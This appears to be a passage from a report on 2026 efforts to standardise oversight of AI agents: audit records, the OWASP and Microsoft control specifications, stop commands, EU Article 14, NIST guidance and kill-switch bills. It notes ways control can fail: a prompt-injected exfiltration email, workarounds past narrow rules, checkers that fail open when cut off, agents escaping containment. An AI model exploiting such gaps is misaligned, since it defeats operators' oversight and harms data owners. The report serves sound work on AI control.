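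Altanai Bisht objected to completely excluding behavioural security and wanted the protocol to supply signals that would help applications detect misuse. Kathleen Moriarty questioned whether OAuth was suitable, saying that people had already found it didn't fit and had proposed alternatives.

Dividing the work lets specialists handle each part, but it makes a complete control interface harder to deliver. To stop an AI agent that works across several companies, an operator might have to end its sessions under one standard, withdraw its permissions under a second and revoke its identity under a third. Products would have to support all three. The IETF has had trouble with dependence between standards before, when SNMP and CMIP shared a data model.

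The authorisation work had also split by the end of the year. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide written after the IETF's November meeting, describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has gone to the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. The other, by Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. WIMSE has a third project, and the OAuth community has produced many more drafts.

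Flanagan (2026) was more optimistic in an earlier survey, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, published in October. Flanagan compares the IETF with the W3C, the main web standards body, and finds "less direct duplication than you might expect". Both accounts can be right, because organisations may divide the subject sensibly while several proposals compete within one part of it.

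The agentproto meeting in July ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised charter. It is unclear whether the IETF had approved a charter by early December 2026.

### The proposal for audit records

Mirja Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a separate IETF group, AUDIT, in May 2026. The draft charter they sent to the OAuth group covers a common data model for audit records and extensions to existing protocols to carry the information. The group would leave others to decide what companies must record and what counts as compliance.

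*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how such auditing could work. The user's software, the AI agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by shared identifiers. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a $40 refund and receives $400. The customer's record shows the request, the AI agent's record shows its call to the payment tool, and the payment company's record shows what it received and paid. An auditor can compare these records to find the step at which the amount changed.

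The draft keeps the main store of records separate from the AI agent, because an agent's account of its own actions isn't enough to convince an outsider. One optional feature provides evidence of which software was running when a record was made, and another enters the record in a log that nobody can alter without detection. The draft also calls for a record whenever an agent's permissions change during a job. An ordinary payment log may show that a payment went through without showing whether anyone had authorised it.

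This is read access, which has usually spread more easily than write access, and companies in regulated industries already have to keep records of payments. But one company's audit records are less useful alone than network measurements are, because an auditor needs records from each company that handled the refund. If the payment company keeps none, or drops the shared identifiers, the auditor has only the AI agent's own account of that step.

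## Two specifications for intervening in AI agents, 2026

Two specifications for checking and blocking the actions of AI agents appeared in 2026, both abbreviated ACS. The Agent Control Standard came out on 27 May at a security conference in San Francisco, and Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification on 2 June. Both are free to use under the MIT licence, and both rely on hooks, which are points where outside code can inspect an action before the host carries it out. But they connect the host to the checker in different ways, so a checker built for one can't replace a checker built for the other without changes.

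### Who wrote them

The first specification, the Agent Control Standard, came mainly from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Its launch announcement lists two coordinators, both from Zenity: Michael Bargury, its co-founder and chief technology officer, and Rock Lambros, its director of AI standards and governance. The announcement also includes a promise that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the text. Zenity can afford the work. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026) reports a large new investment in the company.

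The standard now belongs to OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in software. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which takes sponsorship from security companies, announced the donation on 2 September. The text may have started at OWASP. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* has the same three-part structure and much of the same wording, so it looks like an earlier version under another name.

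Microsoft's Responsible AI team wrote the other specification as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. When Microsoft (2026) released this in April, it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation and was discussing the move with OWASP's AI agent community. Two months later Microsoft published its own specification, and OWASP then took in Zenity's specification.

Both companies have commercial reasons to want common hooks. Zenity can sell to more customers if its checker works with every AI agent, much as makers of network management software gained from SNMP. Microsoft sells AI agents as well as tools for managing them, so it has more to lose if customers can switch easily. But many of its customers also run other companies' AI agents and want to manage them all together.

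### How OWASP's standard works

OWASP's standard defines messages between the host program, which runs the AI agent, and a separate checking program called the Guardian Agent. The two programs may come from different companies. Despite its name, the Guardian can be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. When the host reaches a hook, it sends the Guardian a description of the next step and waits for a verdict.

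The draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has 16 hooks. They cover the start and end of a session, messages to and from the user, tool calls and their results, the AI agent's memory, and the start of a sub-agent (a second AI agent that works for the first). The Guardian can allow the step, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. In an example of *modify* from the earlier text on OWASP's site, an AI agent requests every column of a customer database, and the Guardian changes the query to fetch only the names and ID numbers of 100 customers.

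Each session opens with a handshake that resembles NETCONF's exchange of capabilities. The host lists the profiles, or parts of the standard, that it supports, and the Guardian replies with the ones it accepts. The Guardian can refuse the session if its rules depend on a profile the host doesn't support.

Every product must support the core profile, which includes the handshake, all five verdicts, protection against replayed messages, and a `system/ping` message for checking that the other side is still running. The core profile also includes six hooks: the start of the session, its end, the user's message or other trigger, the tool call, the tool's result, and the agent's response. The other profiles are optional.

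| Optional profile | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Trace | Logs of each step and verdict in a common format |
| Inspect | An inventory of the AI agent's parts at the start of a session |
| Inspect-Dynamic | Updates to the inventory whenever a part changes |
| Provenance | Labels that show where each piece of data came from |
| Crypto | Digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers |
| Audit | A code calculated from the contents of each request, so that later edits show |

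The inventory lists the AI agent's models, tools, MCP servers, memory stores and other parts, so a Guardian can refuse a session that includes a banned model. With the Inspect profile alone, the host sends the inventory only once, so the AI agent could later connect to a new tool that isn't on the Guardian's list.

This core is more useful than the lowest level of CMOT, which let a device conform without accepting any commands. Even the smallest conforming host must offer a hook before each tool call and obey a *deny*. But the core leaves out some things that matter for oversight. A host should offer the sub-agent hooks if it can, but it doesn't have to. The core also requires a linked record of the session's steps, in which altering one entry breaks the links after it. Without the Audit profile, these links protect the record that the AI agent sent an email, but not necessarily the record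 of the email's contents.

### How Microsoft's specification works

Microsoft's specification puts the checker in a software library that the host loads. The company using the AI agent writes its rules in a policy language such as Rego, which many companies already use to decide who may access what. It also writes a short file, called a manifest, which specifies which rules to apply at which point. The host calls the library at up to eight intervention points:

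1. `agent_startup`, before the AI agent begins
2. `input`, before the model receives the user's request
3. `pre_model_call`, before each call to the model
4. `post_model_call`, after the model replies but before the host acts on it
5. `pre_tool_call`, before each tool call
6. `post_tool_call`, before a tool's result goes back to the model
7. `output`, before the final answer leaves the AI agent
8. `agent_shutdown`, at the end of the session

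At each point the library assembles what Microsoft calls the policy input. It contains the name of the intervention point, the item being checked (such as a tool's inputs), details of the tool, and a snapshot of all the other information the host has about the session. It can also contain evidence from other software, such as a program that detects personal data. The rules then produce a verdict of *allow*, *warn*, *deny* or *escalate*. With *warn*, the action goes ahead but the host records or displays a warning. With *escalate*, the host sends the action to a person or system that can approve it.

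Microsoft argues that each existing method of controlling agents has a weakness. An instruction in the model's prompt can't be enforced, because the model reads it alongside text that an attacker may have written. The hooks built into agent frameworks work, but a company has to rewrite its rules for each framework. Ordinary access control can't take account of what the agent has done so far. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a password for the messaging service Slack. The password is safe when the agent uses it to post a meeting summary, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

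The library stores nothing between calls, so the host has to put all the relevant history into each snapshot. If a snapshot omits the fact that the AI agent has read a confidential document, the rules can't take this into account. A Guardian under OWASP's standard receives the steps as they happen and can keep its own record, although it too receives only what the host sends.

### An email to an outside address

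Suppose a company lets an AI agent email only the company's staff, which is the rule in Microsoft's published example. The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, and its model then generates a request to email a customer list to an outside address.

| | OWASP's standard | Microsoft's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | `toolCallRequest` | `pre_tool_call` |
| What the host does | Sends a message to the Guardian with the tool's name and inputs | Passes a snapshot with the tool's name and inputs to the library |
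| Who decides | The Guardian, using its owner's rules | The library, using the company's policy file |
| Verdict | *Deny* | *Deny* |
| Who enforces it | The host, by not sending the email | The host, by not sending the email |

The result is the same in both cases, and it depends on the host obeying the verdict. Chris McHenry of the network company Aviatrix, which tested Microsoft's specification before its release, concluded that a shared standard is "only as strong as the layer that enforces it". He is correct, though Aviatrix has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells firewalls that enforce rules on the network instead of relying on the host.

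Blocking this one call may not be enough, because the model could try to upload the list to a website or post it in a shared document, and the email rule covers neither. A rule that reads only the `to` field will also miss an address in a `bcc` field, and another email tool may call the field `recipients`. Both specifications standardise when the check happens and what answers it can return, but each tool's maker still names its inputs. Network operators had the same problem when NETCONF gave them a common protocol but every vendor kept its own data model.

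OWASP's standard goes a little way towards a common data model. In its inventory, each tool has a general label for what it can do, such as `network.egress` for sending data out or `filesystem.delete` for deleting files. A Guardian could treat every tool labelled `network.egress` as risky, whatever name its maker gave it. This works only if the host supports the optional Inspect profile and somebody has labelled the tools correctly.

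### When the checker doesn't answer

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* fails closed, meaning that an error leads to *deny*. If the policy contains a fault or the library can't process the verdict, the email doesn't go out. The specification also requires a host that receives *escalate* to block the action if it has no way to get an approval.

This is the safer choice for a payment or an email, but it can block legitimate work. If the rules depend on an outside service that scans messages for personal data, and that service goes down, the AI agent may be unable to send any email, including harmless messages to colleagues. Operators under pressure might then switch off the check to resume work. A library inside the host can also hang without returning a verdict, so the host still needs its own time limit.

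OWASP's standard is more exposed to failures of this kind because the Guardian is a separate program and may be on the other side of a network. The core requirements include the ping message but no rule for what the host does if the Guardian doesn't respond. One host might block the email while another sends it, and both could meet the core requirements. An attacker who could cut off the Guardian would then, in practice, control the second host's AI agent. A buyer should ask for a written statement of what the host does in this case, and a later version of the core should probably specify this.

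### Whether different companies' products would work together

OWASP's standard is closer to a network management protocol. In principle, a company could buy its AI agent from one supplier and its Guardian from another, and later replace either. But every hook adds a delay. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, checking before and after each of 100 tool calls adds ten seconds to a job. That hardly matters for an overnight job, but it might annoy someone waiting for an answer.

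Microsoft's specification makes the rules portable instead. A company can write its email rule once and use it in a Python program and a Node.js program, and in Microsoft's example both return the same verdict. This avoids network delays, and the company can start without waiting for any supplier to agree. However, each host has to load the library or a compatible replacement, so a company may not be able to apply its rules inside an AI agent it rents as a finished service.

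The versions for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust all use the same core program, written in Rust, so they are consistent but not independent implementations. If the core departs from the specification, all four will have the same error. Microsoft treats the written specification as the authority and any difference in the software as a bug, which helps anyone who wants to write a competing version. Only such a version would show whether the specification is clear enough to implement from the text alone.

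Microsoft also publishes test cases, each with a snapshot and the expected verdict. Its tests require identical answers from the .NET and Rust versions. An outside developer could use the same cases, but they only test whether the library decides correctly, not whether a particular host carries out those decisions. OWASP's standard sets out what a product must do to claim each profile, but the product makes the claim itself during the handshake. Such claims deserve some caution, because CableLabs failed many modems whose makers presumably thought they met the specification.

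Both texts are also still changing. The Agent Control Standard project's launch announcement, issued in May before the project moved to OWASP, lists only three verdicts, while the draft of version 0.1.0 has five. The sample code on OWASP's site for the earlier version has separate branches only for *deny* and *modify*. A host built that way might treat a newer Guardian's *ask* as permission to go ahead. The handshake should help prevent this if both sides check versions properly.

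Microsoft's specification already has two variants. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists several "divergences" from the original. The most important is a fifth verdict, *transform*, which replaces the original's way of changing an action (for example, blacking out a name). Both variants carry the version number 0.3.1-beta, so a developer can't tell from the number alone which verdicts to expect.

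### How closely the two match

SNMP and CMIP started with a plan to share one data model. The two ACS projects have no such plan, though much of the content in each corresponds to content in the other.

| Purpose | OWASP's standard | Microsoft's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Check a session at its start | `sessionStart` | `agent_startup` |
| Check the user's request | `userMessage` | `input` |
| Check a call to the model | No direct equivalent | `pre_model_call`, `post_model_call` |
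| Check a tool call | `toolCallRequest` | `pre_tool_call` |
| Check what goes into memory | `memoryStore` | No separate point |
| Check the start of a sub-agent | `subagentStart` | No separate point |
| Change an action | *Modify* | *Transform*, in the toolkit's version |
| Seek approval | *Ask* | *Escalate* |
| Proceed with a warning | No direct equivalent | *Warn* |
| Put off a decision | *Defer* | No direct equivalent |

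A developer could translate most everyday checks between the two specifications. They could also be used together, with the host sending OWASP's messages to a Guardian that uses Microsoft's library to reach its verdict. This would combine a replaceable checker with portable rules. The main difficulty would be that the Guardian would have to build the snapshot from the messages it had received.

There was no sign of a merger or an official mapping by early December 2026. Forkast says OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are not formally coordinating their work, although it expects the results to fit together. OWASP's and Microsoft's earlier talks make a mapping plausible, and creating one would take much less work now than after customers have written thousands of rules.

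### Pausing or stopping an AI agent from outside

Neither specification gives an outside operator a command to pause or stop a running AI agent. The host starts each check, and the checker can only respond. Microsoft's `agent_shutdown` is a check at the end of a session, which Microsoft intends for logging and audit, although its name sounds like a stop command. A *deny* at that point, taken literally, would prevent the agent from shutting down.

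An operator can partly stop an AI agent by changing the rules to deny everything. The agent then can't start another tool call, which removes most of the danger. But the model may keep running and costing money, and a call that has already begun, such as a 20-minute data export, will continue. The operator also needs a way to change the rules while the agent is running. With a Guardian this means updating one program, but with Microsoft's library every host has to load the new policy or add a "stopped" marker to its snapshots.

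Pausing is harder because *ask* and *escalate* hold a single action until someone approves it. To pause 1,000 AI agents this way, an operator would have to escalate every tool call and soon deal with at least 1,000 approval requests.

The people behind both projects have considered stopping agents. In *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar, wants the defender's "stop button" to follow an AI agent from one product to the next. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* mentions an automated kill switch in Microsoft's wider toolkit. But a kill switch in one company's toolkit doesn't give operators a common command that would work on other companies' hosts.

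Neither specification defines a message that starts with the operator. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), written a month or two before the specifications appeared, describes what such a message would have to do. An operator might withdraw an AI agent's access to a tool, lower its spending limit or require approval for a type of action, and every supplier's software would have to interpret the instruction correctly. The two specifications provide a place to enforce the instruction but leave its delivery to whatever management software the operator already has.

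### Named support and working products

The companies that publicly support OWASP's standard are mostly security companies, which sell checkers and not the AI agents being checked. Pillar describes itself as a founding contributor and is adopting the standard across its products. Rick Caccia, the chief executive of WitnessAI, calls it "an important step". These are statements of intent, and neither shows that a customer can connect Pillar's checker to another company's AI agent.

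Working code exists for the earlier version. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* describes gateways that sit between the AI agent and its models and tools. These gateways implement every standard hook and let customers substitute another company's Guardian. This arrangement doesn't rely on the host to request a verdict, as long as the AI agent can't bypass the gateway.

The roadmap in one copy of the Agent Control Standard repository, which may be out of date, schedules a sample AI agent and a sample Guardian for version 1. Version 3 would add an AI agent that supports *deny* and *modify*, along with extensions that add these verdicts to MCP and A2A. If the project follows that order, developers will get sample code for logging well before sample code for blocking. Network equipment makers also found it easier to report what a device was doing than to let outsiders change it.

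Microsoft has more to show. Developers can install its library, which is the policy layer in version 5.0 of the toolkit. It was still a public preview in June, with a warning that details might change. Microsoft's page carries statements from 11 companies. KPMG and Aviatrix describe taking part in a private preview, and IBM credits its experience with the specification when describing AI agents it has built for clients. The other statements are weaker evidence. CrewAI, which makes a popular framework for building AI agents, supports the "direction" of the work. Zscaler promotes its own security products and doesn't mention the specification.

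The makers of AI agents already have their own hooks. Geordie's *Agent Control Field Guide* (2026) compared those of the main platforms in August. Geordie sells control software and supports Microsoft's specification, but it based its descriptions on the vendors' documentation. The table lists what each platform offers just before a tool call.

| Platform | The vendor's own hook | What it can do |
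|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | `PreToolUse` | Deny or modify the call |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Tool guardrails and `needsApproval` | Block the call, or save the job until a person decides |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Return of Control | Hand the proposed call to the customer's own software |
| Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service | `always_require` | Require approval for a particular tool |

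All these hooks are optional. Customers must set them up for each tool or action, and no vendor reviews every action by default. Anthropic documents 31 hook events, far more than either specification defines, so a common standard would cover only part of what its customers can already do.

These hooks make adoption easier than it was for SNMP configuration. Microsoft supplies adapters, small programs that connect its library to the hooks in existing frameworks, so customers can use the specification before an AI agent's maker adopts it. At least for a while, this avoids the weak incentives that held back router makers. But an adapter can't reach anything the vendor doesn't expose, and someone has to update it whenever the vendor changes a hook.

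Microsoft's most actively marketed cross-vendor controls rely instead on its own login system. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that it was giving identities in that system to AI agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expected to finish in December. An administrator can then apply access rules to those AI agents and revoke their access without changing their code. The feature was a preview and worked differently across platforms. Microsoft also reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million AI agents in Agent 365, its management service, since May, but that figure doesn't show how many AI agents anyone actively controls.

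This is a form of out-of-band control, but it can be more precise than cutting off all access. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes controls that would let an AI agent keep reading company data while blocking it from making changes. In the email example, the agent could lose permission to send messages and still finish its research. However, these controls are part of a single company's service, so customers would have to rebuild them if they changed supplier.

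### Logging with OpenTelemetry

Suppliers are closer to agreeing on logs. OpenTelemetry, which MCP's maintainers chose to replace their own logging, has conventions for AI. These define common names for the facts a program records about each step, such as which model it called or which tool it used. Each step becomes a timed record called a span, and the system links the spans of one job. In the email example, an investigator would see a span for the whole job and, within it, spans for the model calls and the attempted tool call.

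According to Forrester, the conventions cover model calls, the creation and running of AI agents, and tool calls. The monitoring company Datadog has supported them since late 2025, so its customers can record the data once and send it to Datadog through their existing software. The conventions had no stable version in spring 2026, so adopters risked having to change field names later. Forrester still advised companies to start using them, because adding logs to finished systems costs much more.

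Forrester also found gaps in the conventions. They could show that an AI agent had called a tool, but not which business rule applied or how an intervention should carry over to another platform. They had no good way to link records when a job passed between two companies' systems.

The two ACS projects could fill part of the first gap. In OWASP's Trace profile, the host records each verdict as an event on the span of the step it concerns. A product can use OpenTelemetry or OCSF, a common format for security events. Logging must never delay enforcement. Microsoft's library also records its decisions, and its source code includes a bridge to OpenTelemetry. By default, the library leaves out the tool's inputs and the model's output to protect private data, so an investigator would learn that a particular rule had blocked an email but would have to look elsewhere for the address.

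A company that wants common logs can therefore choose either specification, or neither, and still send much of the same information to the same monitoring software. Another advantage of OpenTelemetry is that it is useful even when only some of a company's AI agents support it, just as SNMP was useful for monitoring only part of a network.

### Other proposals

Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in February 2026 and found that 92 per cent already had a named manager or team for governing AI agents. Given that interest, it isn't surprising that the two ACS projects have many competitors, including the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol for recording approvals, the proposed IETF work on audit records, both versions of AAuth and the WIMSE group's project on identity. *The Agent Compliance Disclosure (ACD) Protocol for Agentic AI Systems* (IETF, 2026) would have an AI agent prove which rules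 it follows before a bank or government service grants it access. Counting the two ACS projects and a draft on stop orders, there are at least nine efforts, although they overlap only in part and several are drafts by a few people.

The IETF draft *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (September 2026) deals with a problem that both ACS projects leave open. An instruction to stop a task, suspend an operation or withdraw a permission may pass through several programs before it reaches the one that must carry it out, and any of them can lose or refuse it. The draft would keep separate evidence that the instruction arrived, that the receiving program applied it, and that it had the intended effect. Server owners learned to make the same distinction when a management controller accepted a power-off command but the machine stayed on.

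The August version of the IETF draft explicitly leaves the meaning of "stop" and "suspend" to others. An operator could therefore have strong evidence that two AI agents obeyed the same stop order, even though one halted at once and the other finished its current payment first.

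## What governments and buyers require of AI agent oversight, 2026

Governments paid a lot of attention to stopping AI agents in 2026, but they mostly asked companies to have some way of doing it and let each company decide how. Suppose a bank uses three AI agents from three companies, each with its own web page and stop button. All three agents are under human oversight, but in an emergency the bank's staff have to log in to three pages, and the bank's monitoring software can't press any of the buttons. If companies had to offer control in a standard form, all three agents would have to accept the same message from whatever software the bank chose and respond to it in the same way.

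### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most important legal requirement for oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, which must let it "come to a halt in a safe state".

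Bringing an AI agent to a "safe state" under Article 14 takes more than an off switch. Suppose somebody stops an agent partway through 200 loan applications. It may have recorded a refusal without yet telling the applicant, or reserved money for a loan that nobody has approved. One provider might let the agent finish the current application before it halts, while another might halt it at once and undo its work on that application. Both could reasonably call the result safe. Article 14 doesn't define the term for each kind of system, so two lawful stop buttons may do different things.

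Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which are tools for a person, such as a screen with a button. It doesn't require a control interface that another company's software can use. A provider may leave some oversight measures for the customer to carry out, as long as it identifies them before selling the system. A separate article requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but doesn't set a common format.

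Many AI agents fall outside these rules. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, one of the main uses Nalley reported among banks.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Once it applies, a provider that violates it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, whereas CableLabs tested every maker's modems itself.

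### The European standards

The EU postponed the rules largely because the technical standards that go with them weren't ready. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has formally accepted a harmonised standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching part of the law. If one of these standards defined a stop message, many providers would probably adopt it to be safe.

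In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by April 2025, but the standards committee missed that deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was about quality management. The planned standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It is unclear whether the committee had finished it by early December 2026.

In its request, the Commission asks for measures and procedures for human oversight. The committee could satisfy this by telling providers to supply a stop function, test it and explain it in the instructions, without defining any protocol messages. Nothing in the published plans points to a common control interface for AI agents. The closest work is probably ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logs, which would help only with read access.

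The Commission can write its own, more precise specifications if the standards bodies deliver late or their work falls short. Before requiring a common interface, it would have to decide that effective oversight depends on one. That is hard to argue for a single high-risk system with its own good stop button. The argument is stronger for a customer that supervises many AI agents from different suppliers, but Article 14 sets requirements for one system at a time.

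### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST takes a voluntary approach. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, sets out three pillars. The first is to help industry develop AI agent standards and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, the second is to support open-source protocols, and the third is research on agent security and identity.

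NIST's stated worry is that AI agents won't work well with each other or with outside data and services, and that this will slow their adoption. MCP and A2A address mostly the same problem. The announcement doesn't mention a common way to pause or stop an agent. NIST also wants the standards to be "industry-led", which leaves the design to companies that gain more from connecting their agents to tools than from letting outsiders control them.

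NIST invited comments by 9 March on subjects that included human supervision, escalation, access controls and logging, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). NIST also planned sessions starting in April to hear what was holding back AI in finance, health care and education.

Some of what NIST has published since then deals with identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a blog post from that August, argues for giving AI agents a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. This work could support a control interface, because an operator has to be able to tell AI agents apart to revoke the permissions of one of them. The two posts are still far from a standard that a vendor could implement.

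Also in October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published more direct guidance on stopping AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies advise companies to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" and to write a control policy that software can enforce automatically. They also recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and testing all these controls before relying on them, because they expect AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

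Each company can do all this with its own tools. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable AI agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. A laboratory that stops its own agents in its own test environment has little need for a common interface because it controls every part of the system, whereas a bank that rents agents from three suppliers does not.

The agencies also define a "control incident" narrowly. An AI agent must have taken significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed it to take. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent email a customer list to an outsider, that email would not by itself be a control incident. The distinction may help in finding causes, but an operator would want the same stop command whether or not an attacker had instructed the agent.

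### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Under the accord, a company should have four layers of supervision: internal controls over its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

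The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

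The minimum standards appear to cover the controls a company operates over its own models, rather than interfaces. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes controls to monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Nothing in the reported terms would give a customer or regulator a standard way to send a command to an AI agent.

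An auditor needs read access to records and test results. If a few audit firms work for several of the six companies, they might ask for records in one format to save effort, but the reported terms don't require a common format. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could discuss a common interface there. Microsoft and Amazon both run major platforms for AI agents but are not among the six, so they would join that discussion only if invited.

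### Proposals for a kill switch

Some politicians want stricter requirements. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September. The AI Kill Switch Act would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. The AI Emergency Button Act has a similar purpose. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents.

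The last of these comes closest to demanding a common interface. One of its supporters, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the AI agents in US networks or verify who built them, which makes them harder to stop. NIST could respond with a standard command, but it could also produce general advice like the October practices. A guideline has much less effect if vendors are free to ignore it.

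The UK government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

### Who holds each switch

"Kill switch" can refer to very different actions by different companies. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which somebody could intervene, from the hardware up to the software through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown. They may not be the AI system's developers or owners.

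The table applies this idea to the shop's refund agent. The examples for networks and chips come from CSET, and the others follow the same pattern.

| Layer | Who would normally hold the switch | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The shop, or the supplier that runs the agent for it | Block one refund | Shut down the host |
| Model provider | The company that runs the AI model | Cancel the shop's access to the model | Withdraw the model from every customer |
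| Network | An Internet provider or the cloud company | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Cloud | The cloud company | Stop one virtual machine | Suspend the shop's whole account |
| Chips and power | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

The shop would normally start at the application layer, where it can stop its own agent without disturbing anyone else. If the host no longer carries out its commands, the shop has to ask another company for help. The model provider can refuse further model calls, but it can't recall a refund that the host has already sent, and the host might be able to switch to a different model. Disconnecting a single chip may not stop the agent, since the cloud company's software could move the work to another chip. Disconnecting the data centre would stop everything running there, including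 the work of customers who had nothing to do with the refunds.

The right choice also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an AI agent that has left a contained environment without its deployer noticing. In the first case, blocking the criminal's address or access to the model might be enough. The second may require companies to coordinate several broader actions at once.

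Anyone who orders a shutdown would have to find out the source of the incident, what least disruptive action would end it, who can carry it out and how to contact them. They would then have to check that it worked. A standard message could speed up the contact and the check, especially if the reply distinguished between receiving the order and completing it. For the earlier steps, an up-to-date list of emergency contacts might be more useful at first than a new protocol.

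Cutting the power may be one of the slowest ways to stop an AI agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally do it quickly. Officials might not know where the agent was running. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own backup power after losing their grid connection. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

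Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The same criticism applies to much of the debate about kill switches. A law can name an official who may order a stop, but somebody still has to connect that order to the software, network or machine that will carry it out.

Even a company that controls every layer can't assume its stop function will work. OpenAI described in an incident report how an automated stop failed to act in September 2026, although monitoring had raised an alert. Regular drills, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, can uncover some such faults before an emergency. A common interface would make it easier to run the same drill on several suppliers' agents, but it wouldn't repair a faulty stop function.

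### What buyers ask for

Large buyers could demand a common interface without waiting for a law, but there is no prominent public example of a government, bank or large company whose purchasing terms require OWASP's standard, Microsoft's specification or any other common control interface for AI agents. Companies seldom publish their contracts, so some may contain such terms.

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight of high-impact AI and, when practicable, an appropriate fail-safe. In separate purchasing guidance, it told them to include contract terms that protect against dependence on one vendor, such as terms on moving data and models elsewhere. A common control interface would help with both aims, but the office didn't ask for one. In Europe, model contract clauses for public buyers of high-risk AI, updated in March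 2025, closely follow the AI Act's requirements on oversight. A city that copies these clauses into a contract requires its supplier to provide oversight but lets the supplier choose the form.

This is almost the reverse of GOSIP, which named a protocol that few products supported. Suppliers now have more freedom, but buyers aren't giving them a common standard to build to.

The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work to have some effect on purchasing, because NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and supervisors' expectations, especially in finance. This is plausible, though Pillsbury sells legal advice on the subject. A bank has to satisfy its supervisors, so it might well copy a NIST recommendation into its contracts. But NIST would first have to recommend a particular control interface, or at least a list of functions that every such interface should have.

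Buyers also had good reasons not to require either ACS specification in 2026. Both were about six months old in December and still changing, and a contract that required "ACS" wouldn't make clear which of the two projects the buyer meant.

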